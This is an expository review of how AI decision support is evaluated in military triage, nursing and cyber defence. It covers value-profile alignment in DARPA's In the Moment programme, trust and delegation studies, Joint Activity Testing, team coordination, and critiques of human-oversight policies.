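*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing such systems and illustrates it with one of these scenarios. A car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are more serious. The baseline system, a language model with no target profile, treats the thief first because of his injuries. When told to give high weight to moral desert, the same model treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". The first decision counts as correct if the target for moral desert is low, and the second if it is high.

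The simplest way to set the profile is to describe the attribute in the model's instructions. Hu and colleagues improved on this with a vote. They asked the model five times with instructions for the target level and five times with instructions for the opposite level. An option gained a point each time the model chose it under the target instructions and lost a point each time under the opposite ones. With Llama 2 13B, the best of the four models tested, accuracy was about 50 percent with no target, 78 percent with instructions alone and 85 percent with the vote, averaged over high and low targets. Five votes under the target instructions alone were no better than one, so the gain came from subtracting the opposite choices.

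In the 2025 comparison, instructions alone raised four newer models from about 50 percent to between 66 and 75 percent. Kaleido-XXL, a model built to judge which values bear on a choice, did best, averaging 83 percent. Its scores varied widely by attribute, with 100 percent on following protocol, for which the dataset has only three scenarios, and 50 percent on fairness, which is no better than guessing.

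These scores still depend on a reference answer, now about which option expresses which value, and that can also be hard to determine. In another scenario, an ambulance crew has loaded a wounded robber when they learn that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The dataset labels switching to the clerk as low on continuing care. However, a medic who normally stays with her patients might switch because she thinks the clerk deserves help more, in which case her choice wouldn't show that she places little value on continuing care. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, report frequent alignment errors in the original 62 scenarios, which they revised and expanded to 200.

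Even on the revised set, their method matched high targets much better than low ones. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it scored 90.5 percent on high targets and 68.0 percent on low ones. This may be partly because developers train language models not to behave in some of the ways a low target requires. Under the 2024 instructions for low fairness, for instance, the model had to favour patients from its own group and let its reasoning reflect its prejudices. A system with this gap would represent some medics much more faithfully than others.

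*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, the company that built these systems, describes a later design in which the language model only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A formula then picks the option closest to the target profile. An evaluator can check the ratings separately from the choice to find out whether a mismatch came from misreading the scenario or from the target profile.

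### Whether a match predicts trust and delegation

A high score shows that a system can imitate a profile. The programme's evaluation team tested whether people care about this, using military medical staff, most of them combat medics. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results for 64 participants on four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

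| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far a person prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | How far a person prioritises patients from their own military unit |
| Personal safety | How far a person puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far a person prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones |

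Each participant first completed the probes. The researchers then selected the available target profiles closest to and furthest from the participant's own. The participant reviewed decisions by three systems and rated their trust in each: an aligned system set to the closest profile, a misaligned system set to the furthest, and a baseline system with no target.

Participants gave higher trust ratings to systems whose decisions more closely matched their own profiles. The correlation was .22 when the systems varied on one attribute and .23 when they varied on several. Alignment therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in trust (the correlation squared). The rest reflects other factors, including how trusting each participant was in general.

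Alignment was more strongly related to delegation than to trust. A one-unit rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system to the baseline by 2.75, and participants chose the aligned system in 85 percent of forced choices between the two. This is compatible with the weak correlation for trust, because a participant who rates every system low and one who rates every system high can both rate the aligned one slightly higher. Their general attitudes weaken the correlation across the group but don't affect which of two systems each of them picks.

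The 85 percent is easy to misread because it was also the programme's target, which Kitware describes in two ways. One is raising the preference for aligned systems over baseline systems from 60 to 85 percent. The other, in Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), is the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. A forced choice between two algorithms can't measure delegation, because participants can't keep the decision themselves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study of 121 people using everyday dilemmas, let participants decline every AI adviser. They did so in 12 percent of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, but in 38 percent when it would act for them.

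These results come from a slide presentation by the programme's own evaluators. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, has a matching conclusion in its title, but an independent replication would be more persuasive. The finding is also about what people say they would do. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as willingness to delegate difficult decisions, but nobody in the experiment handed over a real patient. The evaluators did check one link to behaviour in a less constrained virtual reality exercise, and they report that the profiles predicted the order in which people treated casualties and whom they evacuated.

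People may also react differently when they know that a machine is deciding. In 2022, DARPA planned to show triage professionals decisions from algorithms and a human without revealing which was which. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* describes British trials in October 2025 in which participants learned only afterwards that the "lead medic" was an AI. Blinding isolates the effect of the decisions, but it can't show whether a medic who is content with them would still delegate to software.

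### Agreement as a poor guide to useful advice

The programme is mainly about delegation, so its results apply less directly to decision support, where the person still makes the decision. A system that matched a medic perfectly would recommend what she was already going to do, so its advice would have no value under the value-of-information formula. It might still save her time or take over when she can't be there. McVay and colleagues suggest using such systems as an emergency back-up or to extend what a few medics can do.

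People seeking advice don't necessarily want agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, each participant saw three advisers built from their own values. One shared both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one shared only the decision, and one argued from the participant's values to the opposite decision. When asked which they would consult, participants most often picked the third adviser, in 40 percent of choices. When they imagined giving the advisers new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that shared both. The profile people prefer in a substitute may therefore not be the one they find most helpful in an adviser. The medic with four patients might find it more useful to see what a respected colleague with different priorities would do.

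### Trusting a system for its faults

People may trust a system that resembles them because it shares their mistakes. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested 263 civilians with no medical or triage training. They decided triage scenarios and then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker had made the same choice. The correlation between matching choices and trust was .15 among participants recruited on Reddit and .22 among a smaller group from Amazon's online work platform. This is about as strong as the correlation in military medical staff. People therefore trust a decision-maker more when it agrees with them, even when they have no expertise to justify that trust.

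Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations strengthen trust mainly among people who already agree with the system, but their statistical tests don't support this. Removing explanations had no significant effect, and the effect did not differ significantly between people who agreed and people who disagreed.

Defenders of the programme can reply that it aims to match trusted experts, not whoever is using the system, since DARPA's original plan compared algorithms with a group of trusted humans. But McVay and colleagues selected the aligned profile for its closeness to the participant who then rated it. Their experiment shows that medical staff trust systems that resemble them, but it does not show whether they would recognise a system that resembles the best medic in their unit. Holbrook and Wagner argue in *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) that AI will often need to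 estimate how far people overtrust it and counteract this. Developers have no reason to build a system that reduces overtrust if its score rises with trust.

An evaluator can guard against shared faults by scoring medical competence separately. For example, 80 of 100 triage decisions might have an answer all experts accept, while the other 20 are true dilemmas.

| | Right, of 80 decisions with an agreed answer | Matches the medic, of 20 dilemmas |
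|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 18 |
| System B | 78 | 12 |

An alignment score based on the dilemmas favours system A, but system A's eight extra mistakes will probably harm someone, while system B's six extra mismatches may harm nobody, because in a true dilemma the other option is also defensible. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues more generally that rational delegation weighs an agent's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions available to it. It also finds that trusting an agent with every possible problem would require near-perfect alignment, which is rare in practice.

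### Whose judgement a system should match

A military medic is not supposed to act on some of these attributes. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded and sick soldiers, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one patient before another, and blame and unit membership are not medical reasons. A medic with a high merit or affiliation focus might treat a comrade before a more seriously wounded enemy who had started the attack. A system that copied her would get a high alignment score, and perhaps her trust, for breaking the rule. Other attributes don't raise this problem in the same way. For example, the choice between searching for casualties and staying with a patient can depend entirely on medical need.

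One defence of the programme is that its attributes only describe decision-makers, but this fails once developers set a system to a profile, because the system then acts on the preferences in it. The defence does work for measurement. McVay and colleagues define affiliation focus as the extent to which someone prioritises their own unit, which a researcher can measure without approving of it. A military might want to know how common such favouritism is among its medics so that it can train them out of it.

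A better reply is that policy can limit which profiles a system may adopt. It could allow a system to copy a medic's attitude to risk, for example, but not her preference for her own unit. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names two institutions responsible for policy and for involving experts in law and ethics throughout the research, and their work could lead to such limits. Limits on profiles would meet the legal objection but lower a system's results on the programme's own measures. A medic who favours her unit would probably trust the lawful system a little less than one that copied her, so an evaluation that rewarded trust would penalise the legal safeguard. A system therefore has to meet legal requirements before anyone compares trust ratings.

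The patient's values may also differ from the medic's. Cohn and colleagues describe an attribute for how much weight a medic gives to patients' expected quality of life. A medic with a high score is more likely to give scarce care to people who will recover good function, but a patient facing severe disability might strongly prefer to live. McVay and colleagues list patient advocacy as a possible future use of decision support, with the patient's own priorities shaping the treatment. This could help in choosing between treatments for one person, but it can't determine who is treated first when several patients want to survive. In a mass-casualty incident, many patients will also be unable to state their wishes.

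### The extension to cyber defence

The second phase of In the Moment, which Kitware reports began in April 2025, extends the method to cybersecurity, where defenders must weigh the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. For example, disconnecting a hospital's infected server protects patients' records from theft but prevents doctors from reading them. Two competent defenders may disagree about this, as the two medics did, so a profile of their priorities could be useful.

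However, the results from triage may not carry over to cyber defence. Medics deciding whom to treat and engineers deciding whether to shut down a server could differ in how much they care about a match. Cyber defence also has more reference answers than the triage dilemmas, since investigators can often establish later whether an intrusion had spread. An evaluation should score those parts of the decision for accuracy.

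The second phase also aims to delegate decisions with no human in the loop. In 2023 DARPA expected the research to support both fully automated decisions and partly automated ones that a person could override. A fully automated system is no longer decision support, and no one is there to notice when it repeats a fault of the person it was built to match.

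## Evaluating the working relationship between people and system

A system can match a medic's priorities and still be hard to work with, for example because she can't see what it has taken into account or correct it when it is wrong. Relational evaluation assesses how people and a system work together, instead of testing each alone. The term covers three different things:

- **Coordination:** whether a person and a system can adjust to each other during a task and recover when the system errs.
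- **Trust within a group:** how people divide their trust among a professional, an AI and the team as a whole.
- **Duties to the people affected:** whether patients, for example, can find out how a system contributed to a decision about them and challenge it.

Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A crew may coordinate smoothly with software that gives patients no way to question its advice.

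### Common ground

An influential 2005 chapter by Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods describes how people coordinate in joint activity, which is work where each person's actions depend on what the others do. Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the people involved share. When a nurse tells a colleague that the man in bed four looks worse, both know which man she means and how he looked this morning. If he gets antibiotics while the colleague is on her break, their common ground is out of date, and the colleague may ask a doctor to prescribe them again. Klein and his co-authors argue that teams have to keep repairing common ground, and that coordination can break down when one person wrongly assumes that another knows something.

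Software can do little of this repair work. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) returns to Suchman's point that people communicate against the background of a world they can all see and take for granted. A sepsis model has only the recorded data about the man in bed four, so its common ground with a nurse is narrower. It depends on whether she knows which facts the model used and whether those facts are still true. This common ground was missing when the clinician wrongly assumed that the AI's sepsis advice took account of the pressure in the veins near the heart.

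Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues published coactive design in 2014 as a method for robots and software that work with people. It requires that each party be able to observe the other's relevant state, predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and direct the other, for example by correcting or stopping it. The software should therefore also receive what the person finds out.

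Two hypothetical sepsis alerts use the same model and threshold, and both flag the same 100 patients, of whom 40 have sepsis. The plain alert reads "high risk of sepsis". The open alert also lists the readings that raised the score, with their times, and recalculates the score if a nurse corrects a reading.

| | Plain alert | Open alert |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The nurse sees only a verdict | She sees a temperature of 39.5°C from two hours ago |
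| Predict | She can't tell what would trigger the next alert | She expects another alert if the temperature is still high at the next check |
| Direct | She can only dismiss the alert | She measures again, enters 36.5°C, and the score falls |

Suppose 15 of the 60 false alerts come from a mistyped or outdated reading. With the open alert, a nurse can clear each of these with one new measurement, whereas with the plain alert she has to work out why the model flagged the patient. Both alerts have a positive predictive value of 40 percent, so they would score the same on a standard accuracy test.

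The open alert may still be no better in practice. The list of readings could make a false alert more convincing, or a nurse in a hurry could replace a correct reading with a wrong one. Designers can use the three requirements to find weaknesses, but an evaluator also has to watch what staff do when the alert is wrong.

### Joint Activity Testing

Woods later developed a method for this with Dane Morey and Mike Rayo, his colleagues at Ohio State University. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). A Joint Activity Test has four steps:

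1. Collect realistic cases of graded difficulty, from routine ones to those that challenge experts.
2. Choose the cases so that the AI's output ranges from good through mediocre to misleading.
3. Have people work through the cases with and without the AI.
4. Plot how well people do against how well the AI does, and examine each part of the range separately.

If the AI had no influence, people would perform equally well with and without it, however accurate it was. If people simply followed it, their performance would improve or worsen with its accuracy. Ideally, people would do better with the AI where it is right and no worse where it is wrong, which would mean that they catch its errors.

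The researchers' largest published example is an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. Each case included a chart of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The experiment compared four versions of the display: no AI, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and the prediction and annotations together. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

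Participants were 53 to 67 percent better at telling emergencies from other cases with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. For example, suppose that nurses without AI give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60 percent gain would raise the average rating for emergency patients to 8.8, and a 100 percent loss would lower it to 4, the same as for other patients.

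Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, and performance fell sharply even when the highlighted data did not support the AI's prediction. Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. This is a warning for designers of the open alert, because showing people evidence beside a prediction did not stop it from misleading them. However, the four versions differed only in what they displayed, so the experiment can't show whether letting people correct a reading would have helped.

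When nurses saw the AI's misleading predictions, they got some cases wrong that unaided nurses handled easily. A person could have corrected the AI's mistake in these cases, so the AI removed much of the benefit of having a person decide.

By contrast, wrong recommendations seemed to do little harm in the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues. This may be because many participants had decided before the advice appeared, whereas in the nursing experiment the predictions were part of the display. Most participants in the nursing experiment were undergraduates, and only 12 were licensed nurses. Although the analysis accounted for clinical experience, the experiment is weak evidence about how experienced staff would respond.

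### Why an average hides the losses

Two hypothetical systems illustrate what an average leaves out. Each gives good advice in 90 of 100 cases and misleading advice in the other 10.

| | Change in performance with good advice | Change with misleading advice | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | +50% | −20% | +43% |
| System B | +60% | −110% | +43% |

System B resembles the AI in the nursing experiment. System B has the same average as system A, but its ten misleading cases are far more dangerous. With its gains and losses, the average would stay positive even if the advice were misleading in up to about 35 percent of cases. The meta-analysis of 106 experiments compared average scores, so its overall figures can't show this pattern either.

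The researchers conclude from the experiment that evaluations must at least assess people and AI together and test the full range of AI performance (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). In *AI Frontiers*, they add that fixing each failure a test reveals is not enough, because every test misses some failures and a fix can introduce new ones. They want evaluations to help professionals recognise and recover from unforeseen errors.

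### Teams of several people

The nursing experiment measured individual judgement, but on a trauma team a colleague may notice one person's error, or the error may spread because everyone assumes somebody else has checked. Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Decision Making*, studied such teams by reviewing videos of 12 resuscitations of injured children and reanalysing 27 interviews with trauma staff. They used actor-network theory, which holds that tools and documents, as well as people, can change the course of events. They found that agency, roughly the power to influence what happens next, can shift during an emergency. For example, a team leader may be planning a scan when a falling number on the monitor prompts the anaesthetist to call for blood, and the rest of the team follows.

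An evaluator who records only the leader's final decision would miss such shifts. An AI recommendation might reach the team through whoever is looking at the screen, and a junior nurse might find it harder to contradict than a surgeon would. The study examined teams to guide the design of AI systems, so it can't show how often this happens with AI. Mastrianni and colleagues also compare decision support to clinical practice guidelines and suggest that both may influence how clinicians are trained and how they look at patients, a change that an hour-long experiment could not detect.

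The relationship can also vary within a single emergency. Kun, Mokryn and Shaer (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the US. Their work passes through stages with different information needs, constraints and forms of collaboration. A paramedic can read a screen on the way to a patient but not while doing chest compressions, so a good result from one stage may not apply to the next.

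Wilson and colleagues divide a joint decision into modelling, exchanging and resolving. An imagined case in the introduction to *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* can illustrate these steps. During brain surgery in 2030, an AI system suggests a course of action, and some members of the team disagree. In modelling, the surgeons and the system each form a view of the case. In exchanging, they share information, such as which finding on the scan led to the suggestion. In resolving, they turn their different views into one decision. Accuracy tests examine only the system's part of the modelling, but Wilson and colleagues argue that progress is most needed in exchanging and resolving.

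They also propose eight dimensions for describing an arrangement, including who takes part, who controls whom, how much the tasks overlap, when each party contributes and how much information they share. Some of these have proved important in experiments. For example, shared information led the radiologists to count the same evidence twice. The framework can help a hospital judge whether a published trial resembles its own arrangement, though it doesn't produce a score.

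A simulation can test whether team members share what they know. An evaluator could tell only the nurse that the child being treated takes a blood thinner, have the AI give advice that doesn't account for this, and record whether the team leader learns of it before anyone acts. Repeating the scenario without the AI would show whether the advice makes people less likely to speak up.

### Trust in the expert, the AI and the team

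When several people and an AI contribute to a result, a question about "trust in the system" is ambiguous. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) therefore asked about each party separately. In their experiment, 166 people imagined they were patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in a deep vein. Each watched a technician who used only reference material, worked under an AI that monitored the scan automatically, or asked an AI for help. The technician either made no errors or made a mistake and corrected it, so every scan ended successfully.

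The researchers combined these results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. When the expert made a mistake, people rated the expert lower on all eight measures that the two studies shared, even when the AI helped to correct the mistake. The expert's mistakes had much less effect on trust in the AI and no significant effect on trust in the team. A hospital that asked patients only about the team could therefore miss a loss of trust in its technicians.

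In the medical study, participants also rated technicians as more expert when the AI monitored them automatically than when they worked alone or asked for its help. Technicians who noticed this might hesitate to ask the AI for help, although Kim and colleagues did not test that. The participants were laypeople judging a simulated scan, so coworkers who can assess a technician's skill might react differently.

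*Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "team trust". The term can mean one person's trust in the whole team, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, or a pattern in how the members trust one another, which researchers can look for in behaviour. One problem with questionnaires is that some people may not count the AI as part of the team, but telling them to count it may change how they see it.

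### Duties to the people affected

Patients depend on the working relationship without taking part in it, and they usually can't check the advice themselves. *Where is this coming from?* (Balloli, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports on four focus groups about an AI tool that answers questions about pregnancy and birth. The 24 participants were people who were pregnant or had recently given birth, clinicians, and health workers such as doulas. They disagreed about what makes information credible, but all three kinds of participant wanted transparency and a way to get problems put right. The paper concludes that "trustworthiness must be inspectable and not asserted".

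An evaluator can take a past case in which the AI was wrong and check whether the patient could find out that the AI played a part, get the record corrected and reach someone with the authority to respond. The conclusion from focus groups about a question-answering tool suggests this test, although those groups can't show what emergency patients want. Such tests seem rare. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of systems that can carry out some tasks themselves, found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI error.

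### Making the premises open to dispute

Staff and patients can challenge advice more easily when they know the assumptions behind it. In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) proposes that AI assistants keep a list of the premises behind a decision, each marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The software holds back an important action until people have committed to every premise it depends on. The expert can override this hold, in which case the system logs the risk.

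In Jain's example, a physics teacher is about to move a student on to harder material because he scored 85 percent on routine exercises. The decision rests on the premise that a high score shows understanding. In class, the student can't explain why forces are equal and opposite, so the premise becomes contested. The assistant shows the teacher the premise, the evidence against it, and a short test that would settle the matter. It doesn't show the whole record, because experts have no time to read it while they work.

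In the dispatcher's case, the software would display its advice to send the nearest ambulance along with the premise that the bridge is open. She could mark the premise as wrong, and the software would recommend another unit. She would then be disagreeing about a checkable fact rather than about whether to trust the machine, and later reviewers would have a record of her reason.

In this case, software without data on bridges may not list the premise at all, and the assumptions that nobody thought to write down may be the most dangerous. Holding back an action until someone confirms its premises could also lead to deaths in an emergency, even with an override. Jain is mainly concerned with slower decisions that are hard to reverse, and predicts that the method would speed up commitment without worsening outcomes, and would reduce inappropriate acceptances and overrides. Nobody has yet tested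 these predictions.

### Teammate, tool or handler

Some professionals talk about software as a colleague. In *Redefining intelligence*, a study of healthcare professionals and algorithms, a cardiologist uses an AI that marks high-risk patients in red. The doctor doesn't always follow the software's suggestion to call those patients, and explains that "we negotiate, me and my digital colleague here".

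Wilson and colleagues avoid words such as "teammate" and "partner" because these words suggest that software has human attributes. They want to reserve agency, intent and accountability for humans. Other critics say calling an AI a teammate creates dangerous or misleading expectations, and designers should present it as a tool, or at most a "supertool". For instance, a doctor who thinks of the AI as a colleague may expect it to warn them of a problem it has no data on.

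Cohen and colleagues reply that this objection often confuses seeing the AI as a teammate with "teamness", the extent to which people and AI together produce results that nobody could divide into separate contributions. An evaluator can study teamness without encouraging people to see the AI as a teammate. They also report mixed evidence on whether seeing an AI as a teammate goes with better team decisions, so a high score on a "feels like a teammate" questionnaire is poor evidence of good teamwork.

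Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people in medicine and war who work with opaque, partly autonomous AI systems should see themselves as handlers, like those who work with dogs. A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning but remains responsible for what happens when the dog is at work. Wood argues that this view gives clear lines of responsibility, though he admits that machines differ from animals in many ways. He treats the comparison as a starting point and hopes that people will eventually see these systems as collaborators.

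Wood also distinguishes performance trust, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system might find enemy vehicles reliably but take no account of civilians nearby. Another might strike less reliably but deserve more moral trust because it has safeguards against civilian deaths. A single trust rating would hide this difference.

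On the handler view, a hospital could test whether each user can work safely with the system before relying on it, much as a police force might test a dog and its handler as a pair. The comparison is weaker when hundreds of people share one system, or when an update changes its behaviour overnight. A user who knew the old version well might predict the new one badly and need another test.

### Whether relational measures are objective enough

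Many measures of the working relationship between people and an AI system are based on what people do, although trust questionnaires depend on opinion. This partly answers the objection that a relationship is too vague to measure. Sceptics can also object that studies of it are expensive and hard to compare.

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Harm from misleading advice | Compare decisions with misleading advice and decisions on the same cases without AI |
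| Recovery | Time from a planted error to the first corrective action |
| Predictability | Share of the system's next outputs that staff forecast correctly |
| Exchange of information | Share of simulations in which a fact known to one person reaches whoever decides |
| Correctability | Share of valid corrections that change the advice |

These measures are repeatable if the evaluator sets the cases, planted errors and scoring rules in advance. Two people can code the same video independently and report how often they agree. Videos recorded before the team starts using the AI can also provide a baseline. Sarcevic, Zellner and colleagues (2025), for example, reviewed videos of 25 resuscitations to study how teams control severe bleeding.

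Behavioural measures can still mislead. The experiments with plates of food showed that results from asking people to predict an AI's answers may not carry over to real decisions, so an evaluator should not rely on such prediction tasks alone.

Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and that it takes planning and expertise. They are developing software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier. But a test need not be as large as the nursing experiment, since most of their laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30 participants. A small test can reveal a large drop in performance, though it may miss a modest one. A hospital with little money could begin with the few errors that would do the most harm.

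Comparing studies is harder, because a 100 percent loss in one doesn't mean the same as a 100 percent loss in another if the cases or the unaided participants differ. Hospitals could solve part of this problem by sharing a standard set of cases, and a single hospital could rerun its own set after each software update. Staff who remember the answers would distort the result, so the hospital would need new participants or a second set of equal difficulty.

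## Evaluating the rules and institutions around the system

A nurse who recognises a false alert can do little about it if hospital policy requires her to act on every alert, or if eight other patients are waiting. Governance-based evaluation assesses the rules, roles, monitoring and accountability around an institution's use of a system. Most institutions have written rules on these matters, but those are only evidence of what someone intended. The table gives examples for a hospital alert.

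| What to inspect | Rule on paper | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override | Any nurse may dismiss an alert | Nurses dismiss planted false alerts, and nobody reprimands them |
| What they can see | The screen lists the readings behind the alert | Nurses can point out which reading is out of date |
| How long they have | Staff check the patient before acting | Timestamps confirm this, including for night shifts |
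| What the hospital records | The system keeps a log | An outsider can reconstruct a past alert from the log |
| Who monitors | A safety officer reviews performance monthly | The officer notices a fault that testers have planted |
| Who can stop the system | The medical director may suspend it | In a drill at 3 a.m., staff reach a deputy and the alerts stop |
| How harmed people get redress | Patients may complain | A test complaint produces an accurate account and a corrected record |

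Several people usually share the work of overseeing an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight, using software that looks for bleeding on head scans as an example. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a wrong result for one patient. In the systemic layer, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many scans, and a committee may restrict the software to certain patients. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by demanding that the developer retrain the model.

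Problems can go unfixed when the people who notice them don't tell those who can fix them. If a radiologist corrects the same AI mistake every week but never reports it, patients are protected from it only while she is on duty. An evaluator can check for this by planting a recurring error in a test version of the system and counting the days until a report of it reaches someone who can fix it.

### Whether a human in the loop makes a system safe

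Institutions often defend a risky system by saying that a human in the loop, who approves each decision or can override it, will stop the system's mistakes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that this works only if the person meets four conditions. She must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and see how to reduce it, be in control of her own actions, and want to reduce the risk.

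Each condition can fail even when the written rule stays the same. A stop button may be broken, or managers may routinely disregard what the overseer says. Even a conscientious supervisor of a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the job so dull that her attention wanders.

In time-critical work, effective oversight depends on whether the overseer can detect errors, has time to check, has authority to act and can use that authority without being penalised. Losses can add up quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong.

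| | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|
| All | 50 |
| Staff have time to check | 40 |
| Staff recognise the error | 32 |
| The rules let them override | 25 |
| They do override | 20 |

Staff perform fairly well at every step, yet 30 of the 50 errors get through. Staff may also override good advice. If they do so in 19 of the other 950 cases and decide wrongly each time, there are 49 wrong decisions in total, one fewer than with no human in the loop. The oversight could still be worthwhile if the 20 errors they stopped were dangerous drug doses and the 19 they introduced were short delays. An evaluation therefore has to record how many errors occur and how serious they are.

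If the hospital let staff override the system in all 32 cases in the table where they recognise an error, and they used this power at the same rate as before, they would stop five or six more errors without any change to the software. Training staff to detect errors would help less if the rules then prevented them from acting.

The last step is the easiest to overlook, because no policy requires staff to keep quiet. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Paperwork can have the same effect if accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a supervisor's signature. In the experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, some trauma staff already worried about how coworkers or a court would view an override. A hospital can check whether staff with more overrides get worse appraisals, including when reviewers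 later agree with their decisions.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

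The first problem is that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most people can't do. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone approve every output. Letting people override the algorithm is a more serious safeguard, but Green cites evidence that they follow bad advice and override good advice. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk-score recommendations to release a defendant, and some studies found that they did so more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Policies that call for meaningful involvement require people to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But according to Green, explanations often increase trust in wrong advice,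 and automation bias persists even after training.

The second flaw is that, if oversight doesn't work, a policy requiring it falsely reassures the public and lets an agency adopt an algorithm it should have rejected. The policy also shifts blame onto the people who use the algorithm. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. Yet the officers had not chosen the system, which the chief himself said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

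Green also finds a contradiction in the reasoning behind some policies. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

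Green proposes institutional oversight rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it, by showing that the decision is suited to an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that people can oversee it in practice. Developers would test that oversight in quick experiments with laypeople and then in experiments with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would review the justification and could refuse permission. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

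### Replies to Green

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this evidence but consider the evidence as a whole mixed. They cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' mistakes, and research on what helps operators do so. Green himself cites a study of a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In two experiments described earlier, wrong advice seemed to do little harm among trauma staff but a lot among nursing students. These differences suggest that oversight can work in some settings and fail in others. This supports Green's demand for a test before adoption, but not a general conclusion that people can't oversee these systems.

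Design can also make the overseer's task easier. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95 percent. The software decides if the list has only one entry; otherwise, a person chooses from the list. In some tasks, restricting people to the list made their decisions more accurate. However, nobody checks the single-entry cases, so the method gives up oversight of those cases to strengthen it for the rest. In an emergency service, an evaluator would want to know how many of the most serious errors occur in the single-entry cases.

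Another reply is that laws require human involvement for reasons other than accuracy. A person facing a serious decision may want someone to hear their circumstances and answer for the result. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that their involvement makes the system safe. Green adds that even perfect error correction would not justify an algorithm with an unjust purpose.

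Sterz and colleagues also support Green's point about blame. They hold that someone is morally responsible for an outcome if she can change it, understands the situation and controls her own actions, and that she is an effective overseer if she also has the right intentions. So a well-meaning overseer who could not have prevented a harm is not morally responsible for it. An institution that wants to hold her responsible must first give her the means to prevent the harm.

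### What healthcare studies measure

Studies of medical AI should test human oversight if regulators rely on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and found that they often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely evaluate them.

| Topic | Studies out of 140 |
|---|---|
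| Report a positive result on their own measure | 121 |
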